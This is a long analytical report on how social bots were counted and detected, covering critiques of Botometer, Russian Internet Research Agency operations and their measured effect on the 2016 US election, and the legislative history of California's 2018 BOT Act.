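Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, looked for the cause in the examples used to train and test bot detectors. They trained very simple classifiers on each of 11 widely used datasets, which together appeared in 58 papers. The classifiers were decision trees with at most four yes-or-no questions in a row.

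On one of the most popular datasets, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" classified 98% of accounts correctly, within two percentage points of the best neural network. The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted about earthquakes. On another dataset, checking whether Twitter had verified the account was enough, because its makers had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. A more complex model can reach a nearly perfect score on such data without learning anything general about bots.

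Hays and colleagues then trained software on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for ten datasets. They averaged the share of bots and the share of humans it classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. The software scored between 52% and 57% on six of the ten. It scored much better on three others, which shared accounts with the training data or came from teams that had collected them in similar ways. The software in this test used only four facts about each account, such as its number of followers, but Hays and colleagues thought a more powerful model was unlikely to do much better.

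The labels were also doubtful. The largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data consisted of spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the researchers who collected these accounts called them "content polluters" and did not claim they were automated. For most other datasets, people labelled accounts by looking at their profiles. Hays and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to take an account for a bot when they disagreed with its opinions. A detector trained on such judgements could learn the same bias.

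Detectors also struggle with new kinds of bots. Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022), in *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, describe a test in which researchers train a detector on every known family of bots except one, then check whether it recognises the missing family. Botometer's method did poorly in this test. Reubold and colleagues built a model that did better across 20 datasets by using only an account's behaviour and the text of its tweets, and ignoring details such as username length.

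If detectors learned different things from different examples, they should disagree about the same accounts. Martini and colleagues (2021) compared three methods of finding bots in five political debates and, according to Hays and colleagues, found significant disagreement between them. Keller and Klinger, who produced one of the most disputed bot counts, were among Martini's co-authors and so helped to show how much such counts depend on the method.

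### The case for the detectors

In *Social Bots* (2023), a guide to the field, members of the Botometer team write that the tool still has trouble with accounts unlike those in its training data. They say the best way to get accurate results is still to label a batch of accounts from the population under study and train a new classifier on them. When that is not feasible, they recommend Botometer as the next best choice because the team maintains it, many people have tested it and it is easy to use.

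In 2020 Botometer's makers released version 4, which combines several classifiers, each trained on a different type of bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that it performed better overall, but thought their objections about languages, unstable scores and the meaning of "bot" still applied. According to *Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial by Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, the training data for version 4 included the accounts Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used in their test. This was a reasonable way to fix known errors, but it means that nobody can use those accounts to test the new version.

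Using Botometer in a published paper does not show that its results were right. Ferrara's survey, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), quotes the claim that researchers had "extensively validated" the tool in the field, followed by a list of studies that had used it. One of them is Keller and Klinger's, whose method Gallwitz and Kreil repeated without finding a single bot.

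Cresci, Yang and colleagues give the fullest reply to the critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). Two of the six authors, Yang and Menczer, worked on Botometer. The six accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of testing Botometer on public figures, whose accounts are often run by media teams, and of condemning a whole field after examining one tool. They accuse Hays and colleagues of presenting a weakness as new when specialists had discussed it for a decade. They also say both sets of critics ignored another type of detector, which looks for groups of accounts acting together and does not need labelled examples.

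The point about public figures is fair for the tests on Congress and Nobel laureates, but it doesn't apply to the 230 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected by hand, which they drew from the flagged accounts. The point about other detectors is correct, and it limits what the tests of Botometer can show. But detectors that look for groups can also make mistakes, because legitimate users coordinate too. Reubold and colleagues cite a study by Vargas and colleagues in which such a method caught most malicious campaigns but misclassified 46% of legitimate coordinated activity.

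The two sides also define a bot differently. Cresci and colleagues count any account that is totally or partially automated. Gallwitz and Kreil count only accounts that pretend to be human and that someone operates to manipulate opinion. Cresci and colleagues object that this leads Gallwitz and Kreil to label people who let an application post for them as human. The objection is justified, but it changes the result only a little. In the German sample, Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight accounts, about 7% of the 109, that might count as partly automated: the six game players, a person who posted Instagram links and a local party branch that reposted its Facebook page. None of the eight was trying to deceive anybody.

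The two camps agree on several points. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near" solved and that no detector can find every type of bot. They say researchers should always check a sample of the results by hand and try several cut-offs, and they accept that there is no conclusive evidence that bots influence people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser consider Botometer useful as one step in an investigation. Gallwitz and Kreil accept that automated accounts exist, but say they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot.

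That last claim is still disputed. Cresci and colleagues reply that studies using detectors have exposed harmful campaigns, that platforms have removed accounts researchers identified, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors about bots in 2014 after academic work on the subject. Removal is imperfect evidence of automation, because platforms also suspend people. Reubold and colleagues cite a study that classed fewer than 1% of suspended accounts as suspected or potential bots. That finding also weakens Pew's check on Botometer, which relied on Twitter's later suspension of many flagged accounts.

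The evidence on both sides is consistent if finding bots and counting them are treated as separate tasks. An investigator looking for a suspicious network can check each account a detector flags, so false alarms only waste time. A researcher estimating what share of a debate comes from bots can't correct for false alarms without checking a sample, and most of the best-known figures from 2016 to 2018 were produced without such a check.

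Researchers continued to use Botometer cut-offs to identify bots despite the criticism. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of tweets about COVID-19, notes criticism that Botometer's scores are imprecise but still counts every account above a cut-off as a social bot. It also cites an accuracy of 0.99 for version 4, measured on labelled accounts. *Social Bots’ Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter* calls Botometer the most authoritative software for bot detection and uses a cut-off of 0.5.

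### Hamilton 68

Many newspaper stories about Russian bots relied on the Hamilton 68 dashboard rather than a bot detector. The dashboard's makers kept its list of accounts secret, so outsiders could not check whether the accounts were Russian or automated. In October 2018, the technology site Techdirt reported in *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* that many people regarded the dashboard as educated guesswork at best.

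In January 2023, Matt Taibbi, a journalist to whom Elon Musk had given access to Twitter's internal records, published emails showing that Twitter's staff had worked out the list years earlier from the dashboard's requests for data. They had found 644 accounts, only 36 of them registered in Russia, and concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, then a senior member of Twitter's safety team, wanted the company to say so publicly, but it did not.

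The dashboard's makers replied that they had never described all the accounts as Russian or as bots, and that journalists had misreported their work. Their spokesman had said much the same in 2018. The country of registration is weak evidence by itself, because the trolls in St Petersburg took care to look American. But for months reporters had based headlines about Russian bots on a list that few of them could have described accurately, and the company that could have corrected them kept quiet.

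In a 2020 article for Twitter, Roth and Nick Pickles made a related argument against tools that use only public information to classify accounts as bots or humans. Reubold and colleagues quote Twitter's warning that such binary judgements "have real potential to poison our public discourse". Twitter had a commercial interest in low bot counts, but by 2020 independent tests supported its complaint.

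### The dispute over Twitter's sale

In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. In July he tried to withdraw, arguing that the company had misled him about fake accounts. Twitter maintained that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" users, meaning daily users who could be shown advertisements. Musk said the share was much higher, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase.

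Musk's lawyers used Botometer to tell the court in Delaware that false or spam accounts had made up 33% of "visible accounts" in early July. Twitter replied that Botometer applied different standards from its own, and that the tool had rated Musk himself as very likely a bot earlier that year. Yang, one of Botometer's makers, told the BBC that the lawyers had not disclosed their cut-off for counting an account as a bot, and that a person could get almost any result by choosing the cut-off.

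As in 2017, the two sides were also counting different things. Twitter's figure was a share of users who could see advertisements, and the figure from Musk's lawyers was a share of accounts visible to outsiders. Bots that post often are more visible than people who only read, so the gap did not show that either side had lied.

Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the trial, so no court decided who was right. Cresci and colleagues see the episode as an example of how hard it is to track bots, even when billions of dollars depend on it.

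### The end of live scoring

Botometer needed fresh data from Twitter's free API for every score. In 2023, under Musk, the company ended free access for researchers. The Indiana team could no longer calculate up-to-date scores, so it replaced the service with Botometer X, an archive of scores based on data collected before June 2023. The archive has no scores for accounts created later.

Other companies also restricted outside researchers. Reddit limited free access to its data, and Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on Facebook and Instagram. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but Cresci and colleagues describe the application process as opaque and strict, and say that access is far more limited than before.

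These changes did little to hinder people who run bots, because they can operate accounts from cheap or virtual mobile phones without using the programming interface. The changes also came just as language models began to write posts for bots, and Cresci and colleagues say current detectors fail to catch these bots. Even new bots that are easy to spot are now harder to study, because researchers have lost the supply of fresh accounts they could use to train a better detector.

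## What was known about the bots' reach and effect

An accurate count of bots would not show whether they influenced anyone, because it would not measure how many people read their posts. Twitter and Facebook could trace some accounts to an operator and estimate how many users had received those accounts' posts. In the autumn of 2017 both companies gave Congress figures on the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg troll company.

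### What Facebook and Twitter disclosed

Facebook said that 120 IRA pages had posted more than 80,000 times and might have reached 126 million users, PBS (2017) reported. That estimate combined the 29 million people who had received the posts directly with those who could have received them because someone shared them. According to KJRH, Facebook did not know how many of the 126 million had seen a post, and some may have scrolled past it or not logged in that day. A person who received one post in two years counted the same as a person who received hundreds. Facebook told Congress that the posts made up 0.004 percent of all content on the site, according to The Washington Times (2017).

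Twitter published separate figures for the IRA and for bots. By January 2018 it had linked 3,814 accounts to the IRA, which had posted 175,993 tweets during the election period. In an earlier, smaller count, 9% of the IRA's tweets were about the election. Twitter (2018) said most engagement was with a very small number of the IRA accounts. It emailed 677,775 Americans who had followed one of these accounts or had liked or retweeted their posts, and Fortune (2018) reported that it soon raised the number to 1.4 million.

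Twitter also counted automated accounts with some link to Russia, finding nearly 37,000 in October 2017 and 50,258 by January 2018. The accounts in the first count had posted 1.4 million election tweets between 1 September and 15 November 2016, and those tweets had appeared on users' screens 288 million times. Twitter told Congress that this was a third of one percent of the election tweets people saw. According to its written testimony, Twitter needed only one sign to link an account to Russia, such as a single login from a Russian internet address or a display name in Cyrillic letters. Some of these bots may therefore have had nothing to do with the Russian government.

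Newspapers usually led with the large numbers. The Independent reported that Russian bots had retweeted Donald Trump nearly 500,000 times, ten times as often as they had retweeted Hillary Clinton. Twitter told the Senate that those retweets made up 4.25% of all the retweets Trump received in the period.

### Who ran the Russian accounts

*Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), by the Senate Intelligence Committee, is the fullest official account of the IRA, and much of it describes employees' daily work. They worked 12-hour shifts and received a daily list of opinions to promote. Each shift, one former employee had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and at least 150 comments on colleagues' posts. Leaked documents show managers expected each blogger to run ten Twitter accounts and tweet 50 times a day.

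The Committee thought IRA staff "probably" also used automated accounts to repeat selected messages. Renée DiResta's team at the security firm New Knowledge found bots that were likely part of a network the IRA had bought or repurposed. But Twitter could not definitively link the 50,258 automated accounts it had identified to the IRA. Nobody can work out a ratio of people to software from these figures, because an employee with ten accounts may have let a program post from some of them. None of the Committee's eight published findings mentions bots.

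Some of the clearest effects of the operation came from pages that people ran by hand. In May 2016 IRA staff used a Facebook page called Heart of Texas to announce a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston. They used another page, United Muslims of America, to announce a rally in defence of Islam at the same place and time. People came to both, and the two groups shouted at each other while local television filmed them. The advertisements cost about $200. Facebook identified at least 130 events that the IRA had promoted, and 62,500 users had said they would attend one.

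BetaNews' *Twitter admits that 670,000 people interacted with Russian propaganda bots* wrongly described all 3,814 IRA accounts as bots, and Inverse did the same in 2019 when it reported on a study of the IRA's effect. One of the most careful academic studies of the IRA makes a similar mistake by attributing 288 million views to content from Russian influence accounts in general, although the figure came from Twitter's count of automated accounts.

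### Devumi and the sale of followers

The harm from bots is easier to document in the trade in fake followers, which relied mainly on them. In January 2018, The New York Times published an investigation centred on Devumi, an American company that sold followers, retweets and views. The newspaper estimated that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts, sold each one many times over, and had supplied more than 200 million Twitter followers. At least 55,000 of the accounts used the names, photographs or other details of real people, some of them minors.

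Devumi closed later that year. In January 2019 New York's attorney general announced a settlement with the company and said that selling fake followers and using stolen identities online was illegal. In October 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled its own case against Devumi and its owner, German Calas. The agency said the company had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers, from buyers who included actors, athletes and musicians. The settlement banned Calas from the business and set a penalty of $2.5 million, of which he had to pay $250,000.

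The Commission relied on an old law against deceptive business practices, so it did not need a law about bots. It argued that fake followers deceived people who used follower counts to decide whom to hire, book or buy from. It did not have to show that the followers had changed anyone's mind, and the case did not concern elections.

### Whether bots spread false news

Two large studies published in 2018 asked how much bots helped false stories to spread on Twitter, and they seemed to give opposite answers.

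Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, collected about 126,000 stories that six fact-checking organisations judged true or false. Some 3 million people tweeted them more than 4.5 million times between 2006 and 2017. False stories spread farther and faster than true ones, and the gap was widest for political news. Users who spread false stories had fewer followers and were less active than those who spread true ones, so popularity could not explain the gap.

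To test whether bots explained why false stories spread faster than true ones on Twitter, Vosoughi and colleagues used Botometer to identify likely bots, removed them and repeated the analysis. False stories still spread faster. When they put the bots back, the spread of true and false stories sped up by about the same amount. They concluded that people caused the difference. Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018) quotes co-author Deb Roy as "somewhat surprised" that bots were not the main cause. The test measured only the gap between true and false news, so bots could have boosted both kinds a great deal and left the gap unchanged.

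Filippo Menczer, one of Botometer's makers, warned Mother Jones against underestimating bots, and eight months later his team published its evidence. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) followed 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as unreliable. Between May 2016 and March 2017 these sites published 389,569 articles, and 13.6 million tweets linked to them.

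Shao and colleagues scored a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared these articles. Botometer labelled 6% of them as bots, and those accounts had posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to the articles. Among the 961 accounts that shared the articles most often, it labelled 33% as bots. For the 1,000 most popular articles, likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after someone first tweeted the link. The accounts with the highest bot scores tended to mention people with many followers, perhaps to get them to pass the article on; one account, for example, sent Trump the same false claim about illegal voting 19 times.

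People retweeted articles from likely bots almost as often as articles from other people, which Shao and colleagues took as a sign that readers could not tell the difference or did not care. In their simulation of Twitter removing accounts before the election, removing the accounts most likely to be bots sharply reduced the spread of these articles, but removing the most retweeted accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, reduced it even more.

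The 31% figure warrants caution. Six percent of 915 is only about 55 accounts, and a few hyperactive ones could have produced much of the total. The study used Botometer with a cut-off of 0.5, so it was prone to the false positives that later tests exposed, although an account that posts the same article hundreds of times is more likely than most to be automated. Early sharing by bots also does not prove that they made an article popular, because a program that tweets everything a site publishes will always be among the first to share its articles, popular or not.

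The two results are compatible because Vosoughi and colleagues compared true stories with false ones, while Shao and colleagues measured how much of the traffic to unreliable sites came from bots. Shao and colleagues add that the earlier study covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined, and left out cases in which bots reshared a link that a person had posted first. Bots may well have spread a lot of junk, and people's taste for it may explain why it did better than the truth. Neither team measured whether people believed what they read.

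### Whether the Russian accounts changed minds

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) were the first to test this on American voters, in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter in late 2017 and matched their answers with data on who had interacted with IRA accounts. Over about a month, they found no evidence that these interactions had substantially changed any of six political attitudes and behaviours. The people who interacted with the accounts already held strong views, so those views had little room to change. Twitter had already removed many of the IRA's accounts by then, and Bail told PsyPost that the study could not show whether the accounts had affected the 2016 election.

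Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the election itself in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets posted over eight months by everyone these people followed, and searched them for accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

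In a 2023 paper in Nature Communications, Gregory Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one tweet from Russia's Internet Research Agency, but that most saw very few. Among the roughly 1,500 US Twitter users they surveyed, 1% received 70% of the Russian tweets, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent received about four Russian tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical respondent received none. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, and most of them already favoured Trump. By election day, 75% to 80% of the Russian tweets reached people through retweets by ordinary users, so few had chosen to follow a Russian account.

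Eady and colleagues then checked whether people who received more Russian tweets had changed their views more between the two interviews. They asked about eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and about how far apart the candidates seemed. They found no meaningful relationship for any measure, and for all but one they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is small.

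Eady and colleagues estimated a shift in votes of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% range from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. They compared this with his 0.77-point win in Wisconsin, which they called his narrowest. Michigan was closer, at 0.23 points, but Clinton needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin together, so Wisconsin's margin is still a fair test. The top of the range, 0.78 points, applies only to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults. Spread over all voters, it comes to roughly 0.16 points, or about 0.33 points on the margin if every changed vote went from Clinton to Trump. That is less than half of Trump's margin in Wisconsin.

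By contrast, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) found evidence in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* that Russian trolling helped Trump. IRA staff tweeted 35% less on Russian public holidays, which have no other obvious connection with American politics. If the trolls were helping Trump, his odds should have fallen on those days. In betting markets on the 2016 election, the Republican candidate's chance of winning fell by about one percentage point on Russian holidays, while the Democrat's rose by about as much. The researchers calculated that without any trolling the odds might have moved by about three points.

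Using holidays avoids a weakness of the surveys, in which people who saw Russian tweets differed from those who did not. But the result rests on 15 holidays, the last on 12 June 2016, before either party had formally nominated its candidate, so it covers none of the campaign between Trump and Clinton. It is also unclear why one quiet day should move the odds, since a bettor who expects the trolls back the next day has little reason to change a forecast for November. Almond and colleagues found no holiday effect on the mood of English-language tweets, on the stock market or on early odds for the 2020 election. Their result for the 2016 odds justifies further work, but it is weak evidence that the IRA changed votes.

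### What these studies could have missed

Bail and colleagues and Eady and colleagues studied IRA accounts, which were mostly run by people. The studies of bots measured how far articles spread. So no study described here tested whether bots changed anyone's vote in 2016. Russian-linked bots posted a small share of election tweets, but that is only indirect evidence that bots did not change votes.

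Both surveys were also too small to reveal much about particular groups. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the IRA targeted African Americans more than anyone else, and one of its suspected aims was to persuade would-be Clinton voters to stay home. A national sample of 1,496 people could miss an effect on a few thousand Black voters in one city. Respondents reported their own positions on issues and their own votes, and they may not remember or admit that something changed their minds. Eady and colleagues knew which tweets each person could have seen, but not which ones they read.

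Neither survey covered Facebook or Instagram. The IRA's Instagram posts drew 187 million likes, comments and other reactions, more than twice as many as its Facebook posts, and the Committee considered Instagram the IRA's most effective platform. Facebook estimated that the Instagram posts had reached only 20 million people, a figure that DiResta's team thought too low. Nobody has linked survey answers to exposure on Instagram, as Eady and colleagues did for Twitter.

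The trolls could also have influenced voters through people with larger audiences. Almond and colleagues cite a Washington Post report that two of Trump's sons and his adviser Kellyanne Conway shared posts from a troll account before the election. A voter might then have read a Russian message through Conway without seeing a Russian account. The Twitter data would include this exposure only if the voter followed someone who retweeted the original post.

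The most serious gap in the evidence concerns trust. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to make Americans doubt the election result by convincing them that the campaign had worked. The Senate Intelligence Committee similarly warned in 2019 that fear of such operations can damage a society whether or not the operations succeed. Neither tested the idea. If it is right, exaggerated reports about the trolls and bots caused some of the damage, and the people who wrote those reports share responsibility for it with the IRA.

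### How far it was a panic

Parts of the alarm were justified. The IRA ran a large, secret operation, and its staff got Americans to join protests that Russians had organised. Devumi sold millions of fake accounts, many with stolen identities.

People who claimed that armies of bots had swayed the 2016 US election had not shown that bots had a large effect. Journalists made automation seem far more important than it was by calling the Internet Research Agency's human trolls bots. The best evidence on votes shows no effect and leaves room for only a small one on Twitter, though there may have been an effect elsewhere.

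Some of this was known early. Twitter's figure of a third of one percent dates from October 2017, and Vosoughi and colleagues published their result in March 2018. Other evidence came too late to correct the first reactions. Shao and colleagues, whose study best supported fears about bots, published in November 2018, and the first survey of the trolls' effect on voters appeared a year later. California had passed the BOT Act before either study appeared.

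## California's bot law of 2018 and the evidence behind it

Senator Robert Hertzberg, a Democrat from Los Angeles, wrote the bill that became the BOT (Bolstering Online Transparency) Act. The version he introduced on 5 February 2018 made a minor change to the rules on returning bottles of wine to a seller, apparently as a placeholder. On 14 March he replaced the whole text with one about bots. By then the New York Times had published its investigation of fake followers and Mueller had indicted the Internet Research Agency.

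The legislative file on California's *SB 1001* (2018) includes every draft of the bill, the votes, and the staff analyses written for legislators. It shows what information lawmakers had when they voted, though not what each of them believed. A 2013 California law had made it a crime to use software to get around ticket sellers' limits, and Congress had banned ticket-buying bots in 2016, but no state had yet required a bot to identify itself.

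### What staff told legislators

Staff made the fullest case for the bill in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), an analysis for a hearing on 24 April. They relied mainly on four sources:

- Imperva, a security firm, had found that bots generate more web traffic than people do. Motherboard gave the share as nearly 52%, more than half of it from malicious bots. The figure covers all web traffic, so it does not show how many bots post on social media.
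- Varol and colleagues had estimated that 9% to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. Staff wrote that as many as 15% of Twitter accounts were "fake", which would mean about 48 million users. They left out the 9% and the limits of the sample.
- The Oxford group's five-to-one ratio, which compared tweets, reached staff through a New York Times article about an "automated army" of pro-Trump "chatbots" that had overwhelmed Clinton's.
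- The New York Times investigation of Devumi supplied the details of the trade in followers. It also supplied a figure of up to 60 million automated accounts on Facebook, which the newspaper had inferred from the company's estimate of fake users.

The claims became firmer with each retelling. Facebook had estimated how many of its accounts were fake, and the Times wrote that up to 60 million might be automated. Staff for the full Senate then wrote that Facebook itself had disclosed up to 60 million bots. The staff also attributed the 48 million figure to the academic study, which doesn't contain it. Capitol Weekly's *Hot on the trail of the 'bots'* (2018), an article by a student intern, described the study more accurately than the analyses did, giving the full range and noting that it covered English-speaking users.

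The Judiciary Committee's staff claimed more about the effects of bots than their evidence supported. They wrote that the Oxford researchers had found that bots helped shape British political debate, "leading to the infamous 'Brexit' vote". They cited no study of whether bots had changed anyone's vote, and none existed. They mentioned neither Twitter's own estimate of under 5% nor the finding by Vosoughi and colleagues, published in March, that people, rather than bots, were the reason false news spread faster than the truth.

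Near the end of the analysis, they quoted Varol and colleagues' remark that deception and detection were in a "never-ending arms race", and concluded that finding undisclosed bots would be hard. They raised this as a doubt about enforcing the law but did not question the 48 million figure, although the same detection software had produced the percentage behind it.

Legislative staff were no more sceptical in their later analyses. They repeated the 48 million and 60 million figures for the Senate in May, for two Assembly committees in June and for both houses in August, sometimes by quoting the bill's supporters. They also cited 131,000 Russian tweets and the 126 million people who might have seen Russian posts on Facebook. These last two figures described the activity of the Internet Research Agency, which worked mostly through human trolls.

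### What supporters said in public

In California an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill by proposing it or campaigning for it. The bot bill's sponsor was Common Sense Kids Action, the lobbying arm of Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents about media. It was also the only organisation that staff listed in support. In April 2018 Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Supports BOT Act to Identify Bot Accounts on Social Media* put the number of bot accounts at 100 million. That is close to the sum of 48 million and 60 million, so the group probably added an extrapolation from one platform to a misreading of another's figures.

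Supporters also cited the Parkland school shooting of February 2018. Techwire's *Senate OKs Bill Targeting Social Media Bots*, apparently citing Hertzberg, reported that 600 bots linked to Russian accounts had spread misinformation after the shooting, but it gave no source for the claim. The claim probably came from the Hamilton 68 dashboard, which also tracked 600 accounts, most of them not bots, though none of the sources reviewed for this report traces it there.

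Hertzberg's own argument was mostly about honesty. In a news release that Techwire quoted, he said people could hardly tell when they were dealing with a bot. He asked his fellow senators, "Are you a bot or are you a human?", according to Industry Insider. He told Digital Journal that people needed to know whether they were debating with "real people" or being manipulated.

He also set up his own Twitter bot, @Bot_Hertzberg, to show that a bot could identify itself and do no harm. Its profile read "Automated accounts like mine are made to misinform & exploit users", although it retweeted legislative hearings and earthquake reports.

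The Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to 10 on 30 May. Techwire reported that no senator debated it.

### Five versions in six months

The bill's text on bots went through five versions, which differed in how they defined a bot, what its operator had to intend, and whether platforms had to help.

| Version | What counted as a bot | What was illegal | What platforms had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Software that a reasonable person could not tell from a human | Using it to mislead people without clear disclosure | Investigate users' reports within 72 hours, if the platform had 50 million US visitors a month |
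| 26 April | An account that was automated or imitated a human's | Using it to mislead people about its artificial identity; silence counted as intent | The same |
| 25 May | An account that imitated a human's | The same, but disclosure counted as evidence of innocence | The same, for platforms of any size |
| 21 June | An automated account that imitated a person's or a company's | Hiding its identity to deceive people about its message, in order to influence a sale or a vote | Nothing |
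| 24 August | An automated account with little or no human activity | The same as in June | Nothing |

Under the March definition, whether a program was a bot depended on how convincing it was, so a crude one that fooled nobody would not have counted. Staff for the Senate's business committee asked how the rule could apply to bots with no username or text, such as those that inflate a website's visitor count. They suggested a narrower definition focused on social media.

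The main opponents were business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Internet Association and TechNet. They said the bill was vague and would burden websites "while failing to stop bad actors". In April, Hertzberg responded by limiting the definition of a bot to online accounts and exempting web hosts. He also exempted companies' bots when customers had knowingly agreed to talk to them.

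The May amendments, which staff described as answers to opponents, created new problems. Hertzberg deleted the word "automated", so the definition depended entirely on imitating a human. It still covered imitations that people ran by hand but no longer covered automated accounts that did not pose as a person. He also deleted the 50-million threshold, which made even small forums responsible for investigating reports within three days.

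The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, pointed out that the May definition seemed to cover a person who scheduled tweets in advance but to miss automated posts from a fake organisation. EFF gave the example of trolls in St Petersburg who ran an account posing as the voice of Tennessee Republicans.

The most important change came from the Assembly's privacy committee. Its staff wrote in June that the bill seemed to be based on the assumption that bots' posts are less trustworthy than people's, or will mislead readers who don't know their origin. They asked Hertzberg to decide whether he objected to bots as such or to people who used bots to deceive. Assuming he objected to the deception, they drafted new wording, which he accepted.

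The 21 June draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) made operators liable only if they intended two kinds of deception. The operator had to intend to mislead someone about the bot's "artificial identity", and to do so in order to deceive that person about what the message said. The operator also had to be trying to prompt a purchase or sale or "to influence a vote in an election". An operator who disclosed that the account was a bot was not liable.

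The committee also replaced detailed disclosure instructions, such as the size of the lettering and a four-second minimum in videos, with a general requirement that disclosure be "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" people. The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had objected to the detailed instructions.

The California Legislature's draft of 24 August settled the definition of a bot as an automated account whose activity was entirely, or "substantially all", "not the result of a person". EFF said it had pressed for changes to the definition, and that the new one protected scheduled tweets and automatic holiday replies. The draft also set the starting date of 1 July 2019.

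### How the duty on platforms disappeared

Under the first three versions of the bill, a user could report a suspected bot, and the platform had 72 hours to investigate and decide whether to label the account or remove it. Platforms also had to report to the state's attorney general, every two months at first and later only on request.

The privacy committee's staff suggested amending this duty by replacing the 72 hours with a "reasonable investigation", giving the account's owner a chance to respond, and withholding records from the attorney general unless the owner consented or a court ordered their release. But two days after the hearing, the amended bill placed no duty on platforms.

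The file does not show who insisted on the deletion. Staff for the Assembly's arts and internet committee wrote that the June amendments had ended opposition from business and technology groups, which suggests a bargain. EFF had also opposed the duty and later claimed some of the credit for the deletion. The Senate's analysis at the end of August still listed the business groups as opponents and quoted the sponsor praising the bill for letting users report bots. Staff had apparently copied both from earlier analyses, so the list is weak evidence of the groups' position by then.

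Hertzberg blamed the companies. In *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot*, Eaves (2018) asked him that month whether platforms would have to look for undisclosed bots. He replied that he wanted this requirement, which "to me, would make it meaningful", but that the bill did not have it. He confirmed that lobbyists for Twitter and Facebook were working against it in Sacramento, the state capital. He said talks were continuing, but the amendments published on 24 August, a day after the interview, did not restore the requirement.

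He thought most companies could easily test whether a user was human, for example with the box people tick to declare they are not robots. When Eaves asked whether platforms might sometimes be unable to tell, he said he did not know, and that they should at least make a reasonable attempt.

EFF's letter of 21 May had already addressed this point. EFF (2018) wrote that platforms can look at internet addresses, mouse movements and the timing of keystrokes, but these signs can make people look like bots if they hide their location for privacy or dictate their posts to a computer. Puzzles meant for humans don't expose accounts run jointly by a person and a bot, because the person can solve them. With only 72 hours to act and no penalty for mistakes, platforms would find it easiest to label or delete whatever people reported.

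EFF was right that requiring platforms to identify bots would have led to mistakes, as later tests of Botometer showed, although platforms have better data than outsiders do. But without that requirement, as Hertzberg argued, the law depended almost entirely on deceivers to identify themselves.

### The free-speech objections

EFF argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from government restriction, covers bots' posts because people write the programs and choose what they publish. Courts had already treated computer code as speech. EFF's examples included a bot that tweeted poetry without identifying itself and another that drew quarrelsome people into arguments with it.

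A label can also defeat a bot's purpose. EFF quoted an early draft of *Anonymous Robot Speech*, in which the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo imagined an artist whose work depends on the audience not knowing whether an account is human. They doubted she could convey her idea any other way. This matters legally because a rule that restricts how people speak, regardless of what they say, must normally leave them other good ways to convey their message.

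EFF also objected that the state would force people to say something and could endanger their anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A bot label does not reveal the owner's name, but a person wrongly labelled by a platform might have to prove their identity to get the label removed. EFF also feared that people "may not listen to a human labeled as a bot".

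The fourth objection was that people could abuse the reporting system. In its first letter, in April, EFF described how trolls learn which signs make a platform remove a post, then report opponents whose posts show those signs. Its examples of people silenced by false reports included Muslim civil rights leaders, democracy activists in Vietnam and Black Lives Matter campaigners. It compared the 72-hour rule with US copyright law, under which platforms often remove material as soon as someone complains.

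Hertzberg, a constitutional lawyer, thought some of this "a little over the top". He told Eaves that he did not want to control what anyone said and that he saw the issue as fraud. Hamilton, Madison and Jay were free to hide their names when they wrote the Federalist Papers, which argued for ratifying the US Constitution, and a person may write under a pseudonym, because readers still know they are reading a human being. Hertzberg thought bots were different because one operator could create millions of them and give a false impression of public opinion.

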